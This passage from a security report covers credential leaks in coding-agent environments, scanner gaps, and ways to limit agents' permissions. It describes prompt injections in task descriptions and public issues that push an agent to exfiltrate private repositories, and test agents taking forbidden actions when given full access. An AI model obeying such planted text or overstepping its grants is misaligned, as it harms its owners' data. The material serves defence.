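Other studies report much larger totals. GitGuardian's *Fresh from the docks* reports that a scan of 15 million images in late 2024 found over 100,000 valid secrets. *Thousands of Exposed Secrets Found on Docker Hub, Putting Organizations at Risk* (Morag, 2025) reports exposed keys in 10,456 images uploaded in November 2025. The studies used different images and different ways of checking secrets, so their totals can't show whether the problem is growing.

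Morag's explanation of the leaks may be more useful to a team preparing an agent's environment. One of the most frequent mistakes was copying a whole project directory into an image, including its `.env` file, which could hold dozens of secrets for a large project. Some developers removed the exposed secret within a day or two, but Morag says 75% of them didn't revoke or replace the key, which left it valid. The article gives no basis for that figure, so it is better read as "most" than as a precise rate.

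### Deleted secrets that kept reaching new agents

The leftover tokens described so far come from scripts. In August 2026, a Cursor user found that Cursor itself was supplying old secrets after the user had changed or deleted them. The user, justincarlson (2026), in *Cloud Agent Secrets*, had stored two keys for Clerk, a login service, and carried out a careful test:

1. The user launched an agent and confirmed that it received the stored value.
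2. The user changed the value, saved it and launched a new agent, which received the old value.
3. The user deleted the entry, checked that it had disappeared from the dashboard and launched another agent. The agent still received the old value, and the secret's name was still in the list of secrets that Cursor had supplied.

The user checked six agents over about 50 minutes. Each time, the user compared the value's beginning, length and last four characters, and they never changed. One agent received a deleted value seven minutes after the deletion, which the user took as evidence that the problem was not just a delay. The machine had no `.env` file and the repository had no `environment.json`, so the values are very unlikely to have come from the project.

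The fault did not affect every secret. Three newly added secrets reached agents immediately, and one existing secret updated to its new value. This inconsistency makes the problem more dangerous, because an administrator who tested only one secret might have concluded that they all worked.

Cursor replied that this was unintended and that the user had not misconfigured anything. It advised starting a new setup run from the environment's page in the dashboard, and said new agents would stop receiving the old values once the new Build had finished. It also said it had recently changed how secrets apply to new agents so that edits and deletions would take effect from then on. The reply didn't explain the cause, but the fix suggests that Cursor had stored the values with the prepared environment.

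Until then, the user couldn't withdraw the credentials through Cursor and had to replace the keys at Clerk. justincarlson concluded that customers should treat any secret they had ever stored with Cursor as granted until they replaced it at its source. Cursor agreed that replacing these keys was right. The report covers only one user's environment, so it isn't evidence of how many customers the fault affected.

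According to Cursor's documentation of Builds, changing an environment's secrets automatically triggers a new Build, which should make the manual fix unnecessary in most cases. But if a Build fails, agents continue to start from the last successful one. Suppose the team deletes the package token because it has leaked. Without the token, the install script's download may fail, causing the new Build to fail too. The old Build would then stay active, with any copy of the leaked token that the earlier script left on its disk. An administrator who deletes a secret should therefore check in the Builds tab that the new Build succeeded.

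### Ninety days from the last use

Cursor deletes a snapshot after 90 days without use and restarts the 90 days whenever an agent starts or resumes from it. If a snapshot containing a token was last used on 1 June, Cursor would delete it around 30 August. If a colleague resumed an old agent from that snapshot on 20 August, the deletion would move to 18 November. There is no upper limit on a snapshot's age, so regular use could preserve it indefinitely. Codex's cached containers, by comparison, last up to 12 hours.

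Customers can't delete a snapshot on demand. Deleting an agent through Cursor's interface removes the conversation and files such as screenshots, but not the snapshot. Some Enterprise customers can set a 90-day limit on stored data, but it applies only to conversations. Activating a clean Build stops new agents from using the old disk by default, but the old disk still exists until its own 90-day retention period ends.

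Cursor's *Security overview* says that Cursor encrypts snapshots in storage. Encryption protects a token in a snapshot from someone who steals the stored data, but not from an agent that starts from the snapshot, because Cursor decrypts the disk for that agent. If a secret gets into a snapshot, the customer can make it harmless only by revoking it.

### How to scrub a disk before saving it

Scrubbing means removing secrets from an environment before saving it. In Cursor's documented sequence, the snapshot follows the install command directly, with no scrubbing step in between, so the team has to do the work in its own scripts. The order matters:

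1. Avoid writing secrets to files. npm can look up a variable itself, so `.npmrc` needs only the variable's name. In the script above, single quotes around the first line's text would be enough, because the shell doesn't replace variables inside single quotes. For git, the script can set `GIT_CONFIG_GLOBAL` to a temporary file in `/dev/shm`, a directory that normally exists only in memory, and a disk copy won't include it.

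2. Remove known files, histories and caches. Thieves have already compiled the checklist. Credential-stealing software described by Datadog Security Labs looks in package managers' configuration files, shell histories, Docker and git credentials, the settings of AI development tools and `.env` files. It also extracts the login saved by GitHub's command-line tool. The team should add stopped Docker containers to this list, because Docker stores their environment variables on disk. The clean-up has to run even when installation fails, since Cursor allows an agent to open a failed Build in its failed state to investigate. A shell `trap`, which runs a command whenever a script exits, takes care of this.

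3. Scan what remains. The team knows which tokens the script used, so it can search the disk for those exact values before using a general scanner. An exact search gives almost no false alarms, but it misses copies in compressed files and secrets the team has forgotten about. The search should list only file names, so that it doesn't print the token in the Build's log. If it finds anything, the script should delete the file and exit with an error, which prevents the Build from becoming active.

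4. Save the disk. Cursor does this automatically when the install script succeeds. If the environment's base is an old snapshot, the team should first replace it with a clean one or with a Dockerfile, and remove any old snapshot ID from `environment.json`.

5. Test a restored copy. Cursor lets developers start an agent from a particular Build. In its terminal, the tester should unset the token variables and then ask the private registry for the package's details. If the request succeeds, a credential is probably still on the disk. The tester should also list git's global settings. An address containing `x-access-token` is probably Cursor's own short-lived credential, whereas the one from the script above contains `x-oauth-basic`. The failing test should still run, which confirms that the clean-up didn't delete something the project needs.

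6. Revoke the credentials used during the Build. No scan can prove that a disk is clean, and a revoked token is harmless wherever a copy remains.

The last step is awkward for a fixed package token. Cursor rebuilds active repositories regularly, each Build needs a working token, and creating a new one by hand every time isn't realistic. If the registry accepts temporary cloud credentials, the install script can exchange Cursor's identity token for them, and they expire automatically. Otherwise, the team can use a build secret with read access to one package and replace it on a schedule and after any suspected leak.

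A temporary credential may expire too late to prevent misuse. Pagani and Ivanov found that some automated builds published images containing temporary tokens before the build job had ended, so the tokens still worked when the images became public. A Cursor Build can likewise become active minutes after a script obtains a credential that lasts an hour. The script should revoke the credential before exiting, if the service allows it.

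### What older image tools did

Administrators faced this problem long before coding agents existed, because they configured one server and copied its disk to make others. DCM's *Agent Image Scrubber* documents a program that removes private keys and other secrets from a server, along with cached files that could interfere with the copies when they start. The original server needs some of the deleted files, so the program can pack them into a recovery archive. Leaving that archive on the disk would put all the secrets back into the image, so DCM encrypts it with the owner's public key and still recommends moving it elsewhere before making the image.

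cPanel, which makes software for managing web servers, has a similar script with a similar trap. cPanel's *The snapshot_prep Script* explains that the script saves backup copies of configuration files, and that these end up in the image unless the administrator adds an option to delete them. A Cursor Build needs no such backups. Its machine exists to produce the snapshot, so the install script can delete credentials without having to restore anything.

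cPanel's script also prepares for what happens after the copy. It installs a service that runs when a new server first starts, and makers of other software can add their own tasks. cPanel gives the example of a product with a unique access token. One task deletes the token before the administrator makes the image, and a second generates a new token on each server made from it. Cursor's `start` command could serve the same purpose, because it runs at the beginning of every agent run, after Cursor has restored the disk. A team could use it to obtain the test database's credential, so that no two runs share one and no Build contains it.

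### When the copy includes memory

Some systems save a machine's memory as well as its disk, so that programs can continue where they stopped. The scrubbing procedure above isn't enough for such a snapshot, because each running process has its own copy of its environment variables, and a program that has read a password may keep it in memory after someone deletes the file. Running `unset` in one shell doesn't remove secrets from other processes. The safest method is to restart the machine without the secrets before saving it, or to save only the disk.

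Cursor's Builds avoid this problem because they contain only the disk. But Cursor also hibernates idle agents' machines before eventually deleting them, and it doesn't specify in its security documentation whether hibernation saves memory. The machines are based on Firecracker, virtual-machine software that can save memory, so a cautious team should assume that a hibernated agent retains every credential it had. The install script can't remove those credentials because the agent receives them after the Build, but the team can give them short lifetimes or revoke them when the agent finishes its work.

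## Claude Code's settings file: what secret scanners find and miss

Scanning a disk before saving it helps only if the scanner recognises the secrets that coding agents leave behind. In November 2026, Apiiro, an application security company, reported that it had found more than a thousand public copies of a Claude Code settings file with passwords, keys or tokens in them, and that two popular scanners had both missed nearly a fifth of those files.

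### How an approval saves a password

The behaviour that Apiiro studied comes from Claude Code's permission prompts. In what Anthropic calls Manual mode, Claude asks before running a command that could modify the system, and the developer can approve it once or from then on. Choosing "Yes, and don't ask again" saves a rule to `.claude/settings.local.json` in the project folder. The rule can be a pattern that covers many similar commands, or it can be the exact command. GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file* shows one of each. In the example project, with an invented password, the file might look like this:

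```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "allow": [
      "Bash(npm test:*)",
      "Bash(PGPASSWORD=summer2026 psql -h testdb.example.com -U test)"
    ]
  }
}
```

The first rule is a pattern with nothing sensitive in it, but the second contains the test database's password, which anyone who opens the file can read. According to the Australian news site iTnews, Apiiro reproduced the behaviour with two current models, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, and attributed it to Claude Code rather than the models.

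This is an easy mistake to make. On the ironPeak blog, a security specialist describes glancing at each command for half a second before allowing it, and later finding the settings file in the repository with database passwords and API keys in it.

Claude Code tries to keep the file out of git by adding its name to the developer's global git ignore list when it first writes the file in a repository. That list stays on one computer. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* quotes Apiiro's explanation that the list doesn't cover a clone on another machine, a folder that becomes a repository later, or a file that someone has already committed. Claude Code doesn't add the name to the project's own `.gitignore`, which is copied with the code.

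If someone commits the file above, every cloud agent that clones the repository receives the database password, although nobody provisioned it. Codex removes secrets after setup, but neither that nor a credential broker prevents this, because the password arrives with the source code. Any snapshot of the environment also contains the password.

The file also ends up in published software. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) reports that the security firm Lakera scanned about 46,500 npm packages and found the file in 428 of them, with credentials in 33 copies. Infobae's *El asistente de programación de Anthropic dejó contraseñas y claves* (2026) reports that GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, found 613 secrets from such files in public Docker images. One Cloudflare token appeared in 559 versions of a single image, and deleting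 the file from the project would not have removed the token from any of them.

### What Apiiro counted

Apiiro searched public GitHub repositories from 1 to 3 November 2026. It found 104,185 copies of the settings file in 103,617 repositories. Of these copies, 1,122 (about 1.1%) held at least one secret, with 1,379 distinct secrets in total. iTnews lists 379 database passwords, 122 keys with broad access to databases on the Supabase platform, 43 SSH logins for public servers and 23 AWS keys. Most of the files belonged to individual developers, but 63 organisations were also affected. One had exposed the owner password of a medical-records database.

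A wider search brought the total to 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories. This total includes secrets from older versions of the file, a second settings file that teams share deliberately, and saved conversations with agents.

Apiiro did not test whether the credentials worked. It judged them by format and context, as menow.fr's *Claude Code* explains, so some could be expired or fake. One organisation that Apiiro warned did confirm that its key had been live.

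Settings files with more saved approvals are more likely to contain a secret. According to IT之家's *官方正在修复*, which relays a report by Ars Technica, one in ten files larger than 8 kilobytes contained a secret, compared with fewer than one in 500 of those under 500 bytes. A team checking its own repositories could start with the largest settings files.

GitGuardian published a separate count on 9 November, covering everything pushed to GitHub between January 2025 and 7 November 2026, including files since deleted. GitGuardian found 31,088 distinct credentials in 23,276 projects. Of the credentials, 5,343 (about 17%) worked when they were detected. That percentage may not apply to Apiiro's 1,379 secrets, because the two companies covered different periods and may have recognised different types of credential.

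### Anthropic's reply

Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code at Anthropic, replied on the forum Hacker News that Claude Code had not historically removed secrets from what it saves and that Anthropic was looking into ways to prevent the problem. He also argued that, because Claude Code tells git to ignore the file when creating it, the exposed copies "were manually created and checked in". Slashdot's *Claude Code's 'Don't Ask Again' File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) reproduces his comment.

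The evidence contradicts at least the first half of that claim. GitGuardian reviewed about 3,000 appearances of secrets in these files, and all were in rules with the exact form that the permission prompt writes. People probably didn't type thousands of such rules by hand. The gaps in the ignore list also explain how a file that Claude Code created could end up in a repository without anyone adding it deliberately.

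It is less clear who committed the files. Apiiro traced the history of 1,105 repositories and found that a commit listing Claude as a co-author had changed the file in 539 of them. Apiiro concludes that Claude often commits the file itself. The co-author line shows that Claude took part in the commit, but the developer may have told it to commit everything in the folder.

Cherny recommended auto mode, in which a second model, instead of the developer, reviews Claude's actions. A reader pointed out that auto mode sometimes asks the developer about a sensitive command, and that the answer could save a secret in the same way. Cherny replied "good catch". He said Anthropic planned to prototype a version of auto mode that catches these commands, along with basic secret scanning.

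Users had reported the problem long before Apiiro did. A bot closed a bug report from August 2025 as "not planned" after 60 days without activity, and Apiiro says none of three later reports received a reply from Anthropic. Even so, GitGuardian's monthly count of leaks fell from 12,535 in April 2026 to 959 in October. GitGuardian doesn't know why. Wider use of auto mode, now the default, may be part of the reason, but nobody has shown this.

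### How two scanners did on 1,122 files

Cherny also advised every developer to turn on secret scanning. Apiiro had run two open-source scanners, Gitleaks and TruffleHog, on the 1,122 files it found. Gitleaks flagged 564 files and TruffleHog flagged 643, including 300 that both flagged. Together they flagged 907 files, or about 81%, and missed 215.

| Result | Files | Share of the 1,122 |
|---|---|---|
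| Both scanners flagged the file | 300 | 26.7% |
| Only Gitleaks flagged it | 264 | 23.5% |
| Only TruffleHog flagged it | 343 | 30.6% |
| Neither flagged it | 215 | 19.2% |

Running both scanners is worthwhile because each alone missed more than 40% of the files. The number of files both scanners flagged was slightly below the total of about 323 expected if their hits were independent.

These rates depend on Apiiro's detection, because the 1,122 files are the ones in which Apiiro recognised a secret. If another 100 files contained secrets that Apiiro and both scanners missed, the scanners' combined rate would be 907 out of 1,222, or 74%. Apiiro may also have mistaken harmless text for a secret. If 50 of the 215 files that both scanners missed contained no real secret, the combined rate would be 907 out of 1,072, or 85%.

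Counting files rather than secrets may also overstate how well the scanners perform. If a file contains an AWS key and a database password, a scanner that finds only the key has presumably still flagged the file. The figures also leave out false alarms, which made up nearly all the TruffleHog detections that Kapelinski and colleagues checked in Docker images.

### Why a scanner overlooks an ordinary password

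Pattern matching, one of the two main methods secret scanners use, looks for the known format of a credential. GitLab's personal tokens, for example, begin with `glpat-`, so a scanner can find them with a simple rule and few false alarms. Database passwords have no such format, because a person or program can choose almost any string.

The other method measures how random a string looks. The usual measure is Shannon entropy, calculated from how often each character appears in the string:

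```
H = −Σ p(c) × log2 p(c)
```

Here, `p(c)` is the share of the string that consists of the character `c`, and the sum covers each distinct character once. A 20-character token with no repeated characters has an entropy of 4.32 bits per character. The password `summer2026` and the word "permission" both have 2.92 bits, because each is ten characters long, with two characters that appear twice and six that appear once. A threshold low enough to flag the password would also flag the word and much of the other text on the disk. Scanners therefore set the threshold higher and miss the password.

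According to Apiiro, both tools missed files because a password that follows `PGPASSWORD=` or `mysql -p` resembles an ordinary word in a command, so they mostly fail to flag it. A team can add its own rules for these commands, but the rules will cover only the commands that somebody thought to include.

Checks on the code host have a similar weakness. GitLab can scan each push and reject secrets, but according to the Japanese edition of its guide, this feature looks for known token formats. It would probably block a `glpat-` token but miss a password like `summer2026`. GitLab also suggests rejecting any push that adds a file called `.claude/settings.local.json`. This works whatever the password looks like, but it doesn't check changes to a copy that git already tracks.

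Scanners also miss secrets in commits that developers have overwritten or deleted but that GitHub and similar services keep. Help Net Security's *Developer errors lead to long-term exposure of sensitive data in Git repos* (2024) reports Aqua Security's finding that most scanners overlook almost 18% of secrets because they examine only what `git clone` downloads. An agent's sandbox also gets its code through a clone, so most of these commits would not reach it, and a clean scan of the sandbox doesn't prove that the repository on GitHub is clean.

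### Searching for the values themselves

An image can still contain secrets even if a scan finds none. Apiiro's files contain unusually many passwords inside commands, so the miss rate on a typical agent's disk could be quite different. But the example task's database password is the kind of secret that scanners detect poorly.

A search for the exact values that the team supplied, as in the scrubbing procedure for Cursor's snapshots, can find the password whatever it looks like. The search also has to cover the forms that programs give a value when they store or send it. Suppose that the database user is `test` and the password is `blue/Kite&7`:

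| Where the copy is | What the search has to find |
|---|---|
| A command or a settings file | `blue/Kite&7` |
| A database address written as a URL | `blue%2FKite%267` |
| The password alone in base64, a common text encoding | `Ymx1ZS9LaXRlJjc=` |
| The username and password together in base64, as in many web requests | `dGVzdDpibHVlL0tpdGUmNw==` |

The last two rows look different although both contain the whole password. Base64 turns each group of three bytes into four characters, so the result depends on where in a group the password begins. The search needs an encoded version of the password for each of the three possible positions. Each version should leave out the characters at either end, because the text next to the password affects them.

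There seem to be no published trials of this method on agents' disks, but some of its gaps are predictable. Git compresses the history it stores, so searching the files in the `.git` directory won't find a password in an old commit. The team has to print every old change with git, for example with `git log -p --all`, and search the output. The search will still miss any encrypted copy.

The search also can't find a credential that isn't on the team's list. A program may have exchanged a supplied credential for a new one, as Cursor's agents do when they obtain temporary AWS credentials. Or a colleague may have approved a command months ago with a different password, which is the problem Apiiro found. Short passwords can also produce false matches. If the test database's password is `test`, the search will match thousands of harmless files.

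For the example task, the script that prepares the snapshot should also delete `.claude/settings.local.json` by name and run both scanners after the exact search. Cybernews reports that Apiiro also found secrets in agents' memory files and in notes they wrote about deployments. It advises treating folders such as `.claude/`, `.cursor/` and `.gemini/` like `.env` files.

### How fast an attacker can use a leaked credential

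Microsoft described one such attack in early November 2026. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* reports that an AI agent searched public GitHub repositories, found an application's secret and used it to sign in to the victim's Microsoft cloud account. The agent ran on ARTEX, an open-source framework for testing a system's security by attacking it. Five minutes after starting its search, it was taking data from Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's service for storing secrets. Some of its requests failed because they used the wrong version of the service's interface, but the agent corrected them without human help and succeeded about 28 seconds later.

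The five minutes start when the search begins, and the secret might have been public for months by then. Responding quickly to a leak can still help if no attacker has looked yet, but a team that waits for signs of misuse will probably be too late.

GitGuardian ran a controlled test with a version of ARTEX without a secret scanner. The researchers planted nine credentials in a simulated GitHub repository, in configuration files, old commits and side branches. The agent found eight of the nine in every run in which it investigated the repository. It began looking within 6 to 13 seconds, even when the prompt asked only for an assessment of the repository's security. One was an AWS key that the researchers had removed in the next commit, and the agent recovered it from the history. The model refused to use the credentials it found, so the test measured only discovery.

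The article takes GitGuardian's point of view, and the company profits when organisations worry about leaked secrets. It omits the number of runs and how many of the nine credentials had a recognisable format. The result is still plausible, because the agent needed only git and `grep`, a standard text-search program, and a language model can recognise that `PGPASSWORD=` precedes a password. Older malware was more limited. The Shai-Hulud worm of September 2025 searched its victims' files with TruffleHog, so it would have missed many of the passwords that TruffleHog misses.

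GitGuardian also reports that more than 64% of the secrets it confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked in January 2026. Deleting the file often falsely reassures developers, because forks, clones and git's history keep the old copy. Apiiro therefore advises replacing every credential the file has ever held, and only then cleaning up the repository. In the example project, the developer should change the database password first, then stop git from tracking the file and add it to `.gitignore`.

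## Working out an agent's permissions from its task description

The passwords in Claude Code's settings files got there because developers approved commands one by one while doing other work. Deciding on access before the run avoids those interruptions, but a person or a program then has to predict what the task will need. The example task needs the private package and the test database, though the request mentions neither.

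A predicted set of permissions can be wrong in two ways. An excess grant is a permission that the task doesn't need, and anyone who takes over the agent can use it. A missing grant is a permission that the task needs but the agent lacks, so the run fails or a person has to step in. Either error is easy to eliminate alone, by granting everything or nothing, but keeping both low is much harder.

Some tasks have no single correct set of permissions. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) points out that an agent can reach the same goal through plans that need different permissions, and that its plan is often incomplete when the user delegates authority. In the example task, the agent could run the test against the database or replace the database with a small stand-in that needs no password. Whoever prepares the grant therefore also decides which of these plans the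 agent can follow.

### Four ways to decide

A person who knows the project can write a grant for each task. These grants can be very precise, and no text in an issue can change them, but writing them takes time and people tend to grant too much. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a 2022 finding by Koishybayev and colleagues that 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows had more permissions than they needed.

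Writing one permission template for each type of task spreads the effort over many runs. In *Lingering Authority*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) found that eight templates covered 70 coding tasks, and that templates reproduced the structure of 35 of 36 held-out grants. All the tasks came from the same collection, so the result may not carry over to other companies' work. Mobile operating systems similarly have apps declare their permissions in advance. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) suggests that agents' skills, reusable packages of instructions and code, could do the same. It also reports that fine-grained permissions are still uncommon in agents.

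A classifier is a model that reads the task description and predicts which permissions the task needs. It needs no human effort for each task, and it can give two engineers' tasks different access even when the engineers have the same role.

Finally, the agent can start with very few permissions and request more as it learns what the task requires. Preset rules or a person can approve or deny each request. Zhou and Zhang describe two research systems: MiniScope, which selects permissions to cover the plan an agent proposes, and Progent, which requires approval before an agent's policy can expand.

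| Method | Who or what decides | Likely result for the example task | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant written for the task | A person, before each run | Correct, if the person knows about the package and the database | Slow, and often too broad |
| Template for the task type | A person, once | The repository and the test command, but not this project's database | Too coarse for unusual tasks |
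| Classifier | A model, before each run | Probably no database access, because the description doesn't mention a database | Relies on text that an attacker may influence |
| Requests during the run | Rules or a person, when the agent asks | Database access after the test first fails to connect | Interrupts people or lets access build up |

### Noyan's 600 prompts

Noyan tested the classifier method in September 2026 on prompts from an earlier paper. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) describes a fictional software company with six departments and a written policy on what each one does. One language-model call generated 600 employee requests from that policy without access to the list of permissions. A separate call labelled each request with the smallest set of permissions it needed. Separating the steps prevented the model from wording requests to suit particular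 labels.

The labels largely matched an expert review of 60 prompts. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.917 before disagreements were resolved and 0.967 afterwards.

The 15 permissions include reading GitHub, opening a pull request, running code, reading a database, making web requests and sending email outside the company. Each corresponds to a credential the company could issue or a tool it could block. Noyan sorted them into three risk tiers.

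The prompts also exposed gaps in the policy. In the first full batch, Noyan found 46 cases where a realistic request needed a permission the employee's department wasn't allowed to have. Revising the policy and the prompts together reduced these cases to three. Real companies' policies probably have similar gaps, which would cause missing grants no matter how well a classifier worked.

### Precision, excess grants and missing grants

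Noyan used 500 prompts for training and 100 for testing. The main candidate was RoBERTa-large, a language model with 355 million parameters, which took about 14 minutes to train for this task on one graphics processor. Noyan compared it with Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger commercial model whose prompt contained the list of permissions and six worked examples. The baseline was a simple program that used only word frequencies.

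For each permission, the two language models gave a confidence value between 0 and 1. In the main comparison, the system required a confidence of 0.7 for the riskiest permissions, 0.5 for the middle tier and 0.3 for the safest. Noyan weighted the errors by risk, giving each permission three, two or one points according to its tier.

| | RoBERTa-large | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Word-frequency baseline |
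|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.897 | 0.842 | 0.765 |
| Tasks with an excess grant | 23% | 42% | 33% |
| Tasks with a missing grant | 21% | 11% | 43% |
| Excess risk points per task | 0.63 | 1.12 | 0.95 |

Precision is the share of granted permissions that the tasks needed, averaged over the 15 permissions. RoBERTa-large was more precise than Haiku and made excess grants on far fewer tasks, but it left nearly twice as many tasks without a permission they needed. At these rates, a team running 50 similar tasks a day would have about ten blocked tasks with RoBERTa-large and five or six with Haiku. The test set was small, so the true gap between the models could be noticeably wider or narrower.

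The baseline granted fewer excess risk points than Haiku, but only because it granted so little that 43% of tasks lacked a permission they needed. The error rates therefore have to be read together.

Before running the experiment, Noyan set a standard for real use: missing grants on fewer than 10% of tasks, and precision of at least 0.90. No setting of either model met both conditions. Raising every threshold to 0.8 gave RoBERTa-large a precision of 0.941 but increased the share of tasks with missing grants to 27%. Haiku's most lenient setting left missing grants on 10% of tasks, narrowly failing the first condition, and its precision fell to 0.697. The closest attempt, which combined RoBERTa-large with a fixed list for outgoing email, reached a precision of 0.940, but 18% of tasks still had missing grants.

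Noyan blames the list of permissions more than the models. The permission to read a database covers both harmless test data and customer records, and it accounted for a quarter of RoBERTa-large's excess grants at the recommended setting. Noyan proposes splitting this permission by the sensitivity of the data.

The list would need more changes to suit a coding agent. Its GitHub permission doesn't specify a repository, and it has no permission for a package registry. Even with a perfect prediction for the example task, the service that requests the GitHub token would have to choose the repository.

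### What the 84.4% figure counts

Noyan's complete system grants a permission only if the department's role allows it, the classifier predicts it and no rule forbids combining it with another permission. To measure the benefit, Noyan started from an agent with all 15 permissions. Four permissions are worth three points each, eight are worth two and three are worth one, so this agent's exposure is 31 points.

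Limiting each agent to its department's permissions removed 8.65 points on average, or 27.9% of the exposure. Adding the classifier raised the reduction to 26.15 points, or 84.4%. The rules against combinations removed nothing further, because the classifier never let a forbidden combination through. These results used stricter thresholds than the main comparison (0.8, 0.6 and 0.4), and the system left 23% of tasks without a permission they needed.

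The improvement over role limits is large, but the measure counts wrongful denials as removed exposure, so a system that refused every permission would score 100%. The classifier alone scored 84.2%, and adding role limits raised this by 0.2 points only because two tasks lost a permission they needed.

Noyan's figures also imply a limit on what a perfect system could score. The agents had 4.85 points left on average, of which 0.53 were excess and 4.32 were for permissions they needed. In 23% of tasks, the agent lacked at least one needed permission, worth at least one point, so the tasks must have needed at least 4.55 points on average. Granting exactly the needed permissions would remove at most 85.3% of the exposure. The score of 84.4% is therefore close to the best possible, even though nearly a quarter of the tasks would have failed or needed help. Buyers would learn more from the share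 of blocked tasks than from this score.

### A poisoned task description

The classifier decides before the agent starts, so instructions hidden in a file that the agent opens later can't affect the grant. This is an advantage over asking the agent what it needs. Noyan concedes that the description is still the weak point. If an attacker adds a sentence to it about checking customer records and emailing a supplier, the classifier will treat both as part of the task and grant the permissions.

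Role limits and the rules against combinations would still apply, but they don't restrict an engineer's agent much. The Engineering department's permissions were worth 26 of the 31 points, and the rules reduced this to 23 when Noyan tested them without the classifier. The rules also blocked 9 of the department's 150 legitimate tasks, and 28 of 90 in Data and Analytics. Nearly all the blocked tasks needed only one permission of a forbidden pair, but the rules removed that permission because the department's list included both. Noyan suggests applying the rules only when an agent tries to use the second permission, but the experiment did not test this.

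All 600 prompts described legitimate work, so the results don't show how often an attack on the classifier would succeed. Using a model for this decision also reintroduces the reliance on a model's judgement that Jha and colleagues criticise in most defences, although the agent can't influence this model's decision during the run.

A classifier could find the missing package and database by reading the repository's files as well as the description, but those files can contain an attacker's text. *Aletheia* (2026) addresses this by testing whether a particular coding task needs the permissions that a repository's agent rules request. Its test set combines malicious rules with harmless ones that people have checked.

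A company can try a classifier without blocking any work. In the "observe-only" mode that Noyan proposes, the agent keeps its full role permissions, and the system records each time it uses a permission that the classifier would have denied. This gives no protection, but after a few weeks the company would know how often its own tasks would have failed.

### PORTICO: access that ends with the subtask

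Noyan assumes that a task's needs don't grow during the run. Santos-Grueiro's PORTICO, a research prototype, lets the agent get extra access when needs grow and later revokes it. It sits between the model and its tools and enforces a contract written in advance for each task. The contract lists the agent's starting access, what it may request later, which events end that extra access, and what it may never do.

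In Santos-Grueiro's main example, the agent has to add a timeout setting to one source file and pass it on to a second:

1. The agent starts with the first file, its test and the command that runs the test.
2. It tries to read some packaging notes. The contract doesn't allow this, so PORTICO refuses.
3. It requests the second file. The contract allows this on request, so PORTICO creates temporary handles for reading and editing it. Each handle works for one file and one kind of action.
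4. The agent uses the handles to make its changes.
5. The tests pass, and PORTICO withdraws the handles.
6. The agent tries an old handle again, and PORTICO rejects it.

The handles resemble the capabilities that Hardy recommended, but they also have a defined end. The signal to end a handle has to come from something the model doesn't control, such as a person's decision or a test that PORTICO launched itself, so PORTICO ignores the model's claim to have finished.

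Santos-Grueiro first tested PORTICO on three sets of small, artificial repositories, mainly with the model Qwen3-Coder 30B, and ran each case five times. The first set had 17 scenarios that tempted the agent to do something forbidden. The agent took a forbidden action in every run with full access, in 82% of runs with a fixed list of allowed tools, and in none with PORTICO.

The second set had 37 coding tasks, many of which needed access beyond the starting grant. The agent completed 21% of runs when PORTICO refused all requests for more access. When the agent could request more access, it completed 87% and never went outside the contract. With the fixed list of tools, 97% of runs succeeded, but the agent went outside the contract in about 8% of them. The third set surrounded 14 legitimate tasks with hostile or misleading material. The agent completed all of them under PORTICO without breaking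 the contract.

PORTICO had a perfect safety record, but the same contract determined what it blocked and what counted as a violation, so an error in the contract would go unnoticed. When Santos-Grueiro deliberately put the wrong file in a contract, PORTICO allowed access to that file.

In a separate test, Santos-Grueiro isolated the effect of withdrawing access by comparing PORTICO with a version that gave the agent the same access at the same moments but never took it back. Both versions completed all ten runs. When the agent later tried to reread a file it no longer needed, PORTICO refused all ten attempts, while the other version allowed them. In six more cases, the model received a misleading instruction to reuse old access to change a file, alter Git data or contact a server. PORTICO blocked all six attempts, and the other version again allowed them.

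These results show that the withdrawal works as designed, but not how often agents misuse leftover access in practice. If the agent has read a confidential file, the contents may remain in its conversation after the handle stops working. Ending access early therefore protects better against unwanted changes and network requests than against disclosure of what the agent has already read.

### A price for every minute of access

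PORTICO's contract has to anticipate every file that the agent may request. Parkinson and colleagues propose a looser arrangement, "elastic least privilege", in which the owner sets a wide outer limit and the agent draws on a budget to get access within it. The agent can see how much budget each grant would use, so it can compare plans by how much access they need. It can return access early to save budget, and every grant expires automatically. A fixed ceiling rules out certain combinations of access, however much budget the agent has.

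The cost per minute depends on three things:

```
cost per minute = s × Σ (h × w)
s = 1 / (1 − φ)
```

Here, `w` is the power of each extra permission, with 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The factor `h` starts at 1 and rises when the agent has made other requests recently. The value `φ` is the share of a forbidden combination that the session already contains. The forbidden combination in the example is untrusted input, private data and an external channel, much like Willison's lethal trifecta.

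The user in the example has 48 private repositories and works on two public ones. The agent has a budget of 600 units, which refills at 5 units a minute, and can always read the public repositories' issues. Anyone can write such issues, so the session already contains untrusted input, and `s` is 1.5. The agent has to fix a failing build in one of the public repositories:

| Minutes | Extra access | Cost per minute | Total |
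|---|---|---|---|
| 40 to 46 | Reading the code, to find the fault | 1.5 | 9 |
| 46 to 52 | Reading and writing, to fix it | About 14 | 84 |

Writing to a public repository adds an external channel, which doubles `s` to 3. Read and write access together would then use 12 units a minute, and the recent request for read access raises this to about 14. The agent pushes the fix and returns both permissions. It has used 93 units and held write access for 6 minutes.

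Parkinson and colleagues compare this with requesting both permissions at the start for 20 minutes, which would total 240 units. Most of the reduction comes from returning the access early. If the agent had requested both at the start but returned them after the same 12 minutes, the total would have been 144 units.

The second half of the example is an attack. The agent is summarising issues in the other public repository when it reads an instruction to collect the user's private code and publish it. It requests access to one private repository a minute and gets eight before its remaining budget is too small for a ninth. The system then sends the owner a request for approval, which eventually covers 22 repositories. The budget runs out about ten minutes later, and the agent loses access to all eight.

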